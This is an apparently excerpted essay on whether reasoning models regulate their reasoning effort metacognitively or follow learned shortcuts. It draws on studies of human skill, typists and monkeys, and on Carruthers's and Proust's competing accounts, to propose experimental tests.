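Hu and Wang compare a reasoning model's fixed policy to human skill, which also becomes automatic with practice. They cite the psychologist Gordon Logan, whose 1988 theory holds that practice lets people remember answers they once had to work out. Someone asked which letter comes three places after F counts at first, and takes longer for larger numbers. After enough repetitions, she remembers that the answer is I. The comparison suggests that a policy's origin in training doesn't rule out a model regulating its effort, since the same argument would rule out skilled people regulating theirs.

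Practice can have two different results, though. The girl who doubts her sums may at first have to remind herself to check when something feels wrong. Later she checks automatically, but still only when something feels wrong, so her habit depends on her doubt. Another child may begin the same way but notice that his doubts usually concern carries. If he ends up checking every sum with a carry, whether or not he doubts it, his habit has changed from regulation to a mapping.

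Skilled typists show that behaviour can become automatic through years of practice and still be monitored for errors. Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) had a computer secretly correct some of the typists' errors on the screen and insert errors they hadn't made. The typists slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen looked right, but not after the inserted ones. Yet when asked, they tended to accept what the screen showed.

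The useful question about a reasoning model is whether training preserved an estimate of how much reasoning a problem needs or replaced it with a shortcut. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could do either. If a simple cue in the prompt predicts the right length almost as well as the estimate would, training puts little pressure on the model to keep the estimate. That pressure would be stronger on problems that look alike but go differently from one attempt to the next.

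### Monkeys that decline to answer

Suppose the decisive experiment shows that raising a model's internal signal of likely success makes it stop reasoning sooner. Philosophers who study animal minds disagree about whether this kind of result amounts to metacognition.

In experiments by J. David Smith and colleagues (1997), monkeys judged whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. A right answer earned food, a wrong one brought a delay, and a third response let the monkey skip the trial. The monkeys used the third response mostly for boxes near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they were most likely to be wrong. People given the same task responded similarly, and said they skipped trials when they felt uncertain.

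Peter Carruthers (2008), in *Meta-cognition in Animals*, argues that the monkeys' behaviour has a first-order explanation, which involves only states about the world and none about the monkeys' own minds. When a box is near the boundary between dense and sparse, the monkey weakly believes that it is dense and weakly believes that it is sparse. The monkey also wants food and dislikes delays. Neither answer is very attractive, so it takes the third option.

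Carruthers adds a mechanism for cases where two actions are about equally attractive. It delays the animal's choice and makes it gather more information, for instance by looking again. This halting rule makes the animal do more work when it is torn, but the animal doesn't have to represent that it is torn.

Joëlle Proust (2013), in *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, accepts that animals can do this without any concept of belief or doubt, but denies that the process is therefore first-order. In what she calls procedural metacognition, a thinker evaluates its own mental activity using cues that the activity generates, such as how easily an answer comes or how quickly the evidence converges. People usually experience these cues as feelings, like the feeling of knowing. The cues reflect how the thinking is going, so the same box could produce different cues in a rested monkey and a tired one.

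An experiment by Robert Hampton (2001) seems to support Proust's view. Monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test, before any of the test pictures appeared. They did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. They could not have judged how good their memory was from anything on the screen. Carruthers can reply that a strong memory might cause a monkey to choose the test, just as a strong belief causes prompt action, without the monkey representing that it remembers.

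Neither philosopher was writing about reasoning models, but their criteria sort possible halting rules differently.

| What ends the reasoning | By Proust's criterion | By Carruthers's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of this kind usually get about 5,000 tokens | Not metacognition | Not metacognition |
| The reasoning has converged on one answer | Metacognition, if the model uses the convergence to evaluate its work | A strong belief about the problem |
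| The model represents its own answer as probably right | Metacognition | Metacognition |

If Proust is right, a model can regulate its effort with a stopping rule that it learned in training and can't describe, as long as the signal to stop comes from the activity itself. An experimenter could test this by changing the work while leaving the model's initial estimate alone, for instance by inserting an error into a half-written trace and checking whether the model goes on for longer. A model whose reasoning length depended only on its first reading of the prompt would fail, even if that length suited the problem perfectly.

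On Carruthers's view, there would still be a simpler explanation if a model passed both tests. The model might hold beliefs of varying strength about the problem and stop when one becomes strong enough, like the viewer of the moving dots who answers when one direction leads by three votes. This could be an effective way to control effort. Once a solver has an answer, the strength of its belief that the answer is 725 will usually rise and fall with its estimate of being right, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

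A learned mapping and regulation during reasoning can be told apart when the solver's reliability changes but the problem doesn't. A bookkeeper who knows she makes slips late at night may recheck a total she would have trusted in the morning, even though it looks just as right to her, because she takes her own reliability into account. An experimenter could test a model in a similar way by telling it, truthfully, that it has been failing on a certain kind of sum, then seeing whether it checks those sums more but not others. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the model had merely taken the remark as a request to be careful.
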